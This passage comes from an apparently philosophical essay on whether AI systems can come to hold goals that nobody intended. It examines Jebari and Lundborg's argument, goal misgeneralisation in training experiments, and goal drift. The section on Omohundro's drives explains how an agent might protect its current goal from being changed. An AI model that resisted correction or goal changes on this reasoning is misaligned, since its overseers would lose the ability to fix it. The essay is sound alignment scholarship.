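Samuel's position also depends on his view of people. He wrote that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. But people's desires also have causes they didn't choose, such as their genes and upbringing, and few would conclude from this that people have no goals. So having outside causes can't by itself disqualify a machine's goals either.

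Samuel (1981) still held his position two decades later, endorsing Wiener's 1952 view that the danger of machines lay in human stupidity and not in any independent will of their own. Wiener had based this partly on computers being less complex than the brain. Samuel accepted that the gap had narrowed but thought the conclusion still held.

### Can a narrow system come to want more?

The most careful modern argument is narrower than Lovelace's or Samuel's. Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, respond to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that agent-like behaviour might emerge spontaneously in a powerful AI. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. They define a desire as a disposition to take whatever actions the agent believes will bring something about, so a desire need not involve any feeling. Their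 argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Action requires both beliefs and desires. Beliefs are like a map and desires like destinations, and improving the map does not supply a destination.
2. An agent is general to the extent that its desires are "productive", meaning that they can direct its behaviour in many kinds of situation.
3. The world can confirm or refute an agent's beliefs, but only its existing desires can reinforce a new desire.
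4. Without outside influence, new desires must therefore come from old ones.
5. A desire cannot produce another that is more productive than itself.
6. A narrow system therefore cannot become a general agent by itself, however intelligent it becomes.

A rabbit's hunger is productive in this sense, because it can lead the rabbit to any food it learns about. AlphaZero's desire is only to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position. Jebari and Lundborg point out that if it wanted to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play. A robot vacuum cleaner may also have no desire for a clean room and only be following a rule to turn when it bumps into something.

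These examples are a good reason not to read too much into behaviour, but they don't show that every machine is so limited. Jebari and Lundborg discuss an objection about a robot lawnmower that learns that sticks get in its way and decides to remove the tree they fall from. They reply that real machines of this kind have much more specific desires. That is probably true of most lawnmowers, but one that represented a mown lawn as its aim and planned how to achieve it could infer that removing the tree would help. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such a planner.

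The claim that the world cannot reinforce desires is more doubtful. Jebari and Lundborg say that a person can check whether it is raining by looking out of the window, but can come to want rain only through some other desire. However, *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes how people's desires also change by association. In the human brain, things that predict a reward can become rewarding themselves. For example, many people first want money to get food and other things, and later pursue it for its own sake.

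The desire for money does come from older desires such as hunger, as Jebari and Lundborg could reply, but this creates a problem for their claim that a desire cannot produce a more productive one. They support that claim with AlphaZero, whose desire for a winning position can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not the other way around. This holds for reasoning from ends to means, but a desire formed by association can continue without the one that produced it. A person who first worked to eat may keep earning long after food is secure, and the desire for money then guides decisions that have nothing to do with hunger.

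Evidence from software only partly supports this objection. In one of Langosco's games, the program kept collecting keys even when extra keys were no longer useful for opening chests. But collecting keys is no broader an aim than opening chests, so the game doesn't show a narrow aim producing a broader one.

A system can also start with one general desire that produces many specific ones. Turing imagined a machine built to carry out any instruction that it classed as well established. If it had accepted that everything its teacher says is true, and then heard the teacher say "Do your homework now", it would start its homework. The machine would set out to do different things depending on what it learned, but only because its designers had built in a general rule to obey such instructions.

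Language models trained to follow instructions are similar, since one model can take on tasks in many fields. Jebari and Lundborg thought that only someone who wanted a general agent would be likely to make one, and developers have since set out to do so. Their argument starts from a narrow system, so it has little bearing on these models. They also distinguish spontaneous emergence from researchers building a general agent that they believe is narrow. They consider such a mistake unlikely but leave a full argument against it for another time.

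### What counts as outside influence?

Jebari and Lundborg allow that an agent can acquire new desires with outside help, which for them includes natural selection as well as programmers. They call selection pressure "a kind of 'programmer'".

By that standard, training is also an outside influence, because a separate program scores the network and changes its weights. So are customers' ratings, even though the refund-giving agent stores them in its own memory, and so is a cosmic ray that flips a bit. The conclusion rules out none of these as a source of goals. It cannot rule out unintended interactions in general either, because a program's interactions with its environment are by definition outside influences.

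The argument still rules out a narrow system that acquires broader goals merely by reasoning more, with no correction from anything else. Such a system may well be impossible, but that is a much weaker claim than that software cannot acquire goals nobody chose.

Even this weaker claim is hard to defend if the system can run its own search. In a passage that Jebari and Lundborg quote, Bostrom worries about purposive behaviour arising from "powerful search processes". Suppose a chess program generates thousands of small programs for choosing moves and keeps those that win most often. This is selection, which Jebari and Lundborg accept could produce general agency. If they count the search as an outside influence on the small programs, their argument doesn't address Bostrom's worry. If they count it as part of the chess program, then a process inside a narrow system could produce general agency,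 which they say is impossible.

Their remaining argument is practical. They note that evolution took billions of years to produce animals with productive desires, and that evolutionary computing is slow unless researchers guide it. The soups of random programs partly support this, since they produced nothing like a general agent. But guided training is much faster, and it can produce goals the researchers did not intend, as it did in the CoinRun experiments.

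### Would an agent keep the goal it has?

An accidental goal matters more if it lasts. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including a tendency to protect their goals from change, unless designers counteract them.

Suppose an agent's goal is to collect stamps, and it expects to get 1,000 more this year. If somebody changed its goal to collecting coins, it would get no more stamps. The agent judges the change by its present goal, which counts only stamps, so it scores keeping the goal at 1,000 and changing it at 0, regardless of how many coins it would collect.

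This argument applies equally whether a person or a memory fault made stamps the agent's goal. If it is sound, it gives no reason to think accidental goals are unlikely, and it suggests that they would be hard to remove from a capable agent. But it assumes that the agent judges everything, including changes to itself, by a definite goal. Defenders of the argument say that people change their aims because evolution left them with competing impulses. Training may leave networks in a similar state, and several models in Menon and colleagues' investment simulation drifted from the goal in their instructions without any sign of defending it.

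The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued in 2020 that even a highly intelligent machine with a definite goal might change that goal. One of his reasons is that a goal depends on how the agent understands the world. A machine told to make as many paper clips as possible might have to decide whether a bent wire still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left to hold. If it decides the wire doesn't count, it has a reason to stop before it uses up all the paper. More precise wording wouldn't remove the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. A goal that mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would be hard to interpret today.

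Totschnig's other reason is that a general AI would understand that a goal has force only if some value supports it, and so would drop a goal it found unsupported. He considers this incontrovertible, but an agent can understand a reason without being motivated by it. An anthropologist can learn why a community forbids a food and still eat it at home. Jebari and Lundborg's premise that beliefs alone cannot cause action contradicts Totschnig. If they are right, learning about values would change a machine's goal only if the machine already cared about having a justified one. Totschnig's point about paper clips is easier to defend, because a new belief about what counts as a paper clip can change what an agent does even if its desire stays the same.

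Herd and colleagues call this kind of change representation drift. In their example, a person who cares about pets comes to think of cows as pets and starts protecting cows too. The other way learning can alter goals is what they call motivation drift, in which the preferences themselves change, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In neither case does the agent decide to have different goals, so it never compares the two futures, and the stamp collector's reasoning doesn't protect its goals unless it foresees the drift and can prevent it.

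Some agents might also change their goals deliberately. Herd and colleagues imagine offering a person an implant that gives constant joy with no ill effects. Someone who judges the offer by their present goals will refuse, because those goals would go unfulfilled, while someone who wants the most total future reward will accept. Whether a machine protects its goals may therefore depend on how it evaluates its choices.

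Herd and colleagues' paper is theoretical and relies heavily on comparisons with people, so it cannot show how common such changes would be in software. It does identify a difficulty for designers. They could prevent motivation drift by fixing a machine's goals permanently, but the machine would then depend entirely on how it interprets those goals, and learning can change that interpretation. People have some protection against this because they attach value to many things separately. A Christian who began helping the poor because she believed God wanted it may continue after losing her faith, because she has learned to value helping them in its own right. But the same kind of learning leads other people to collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry.
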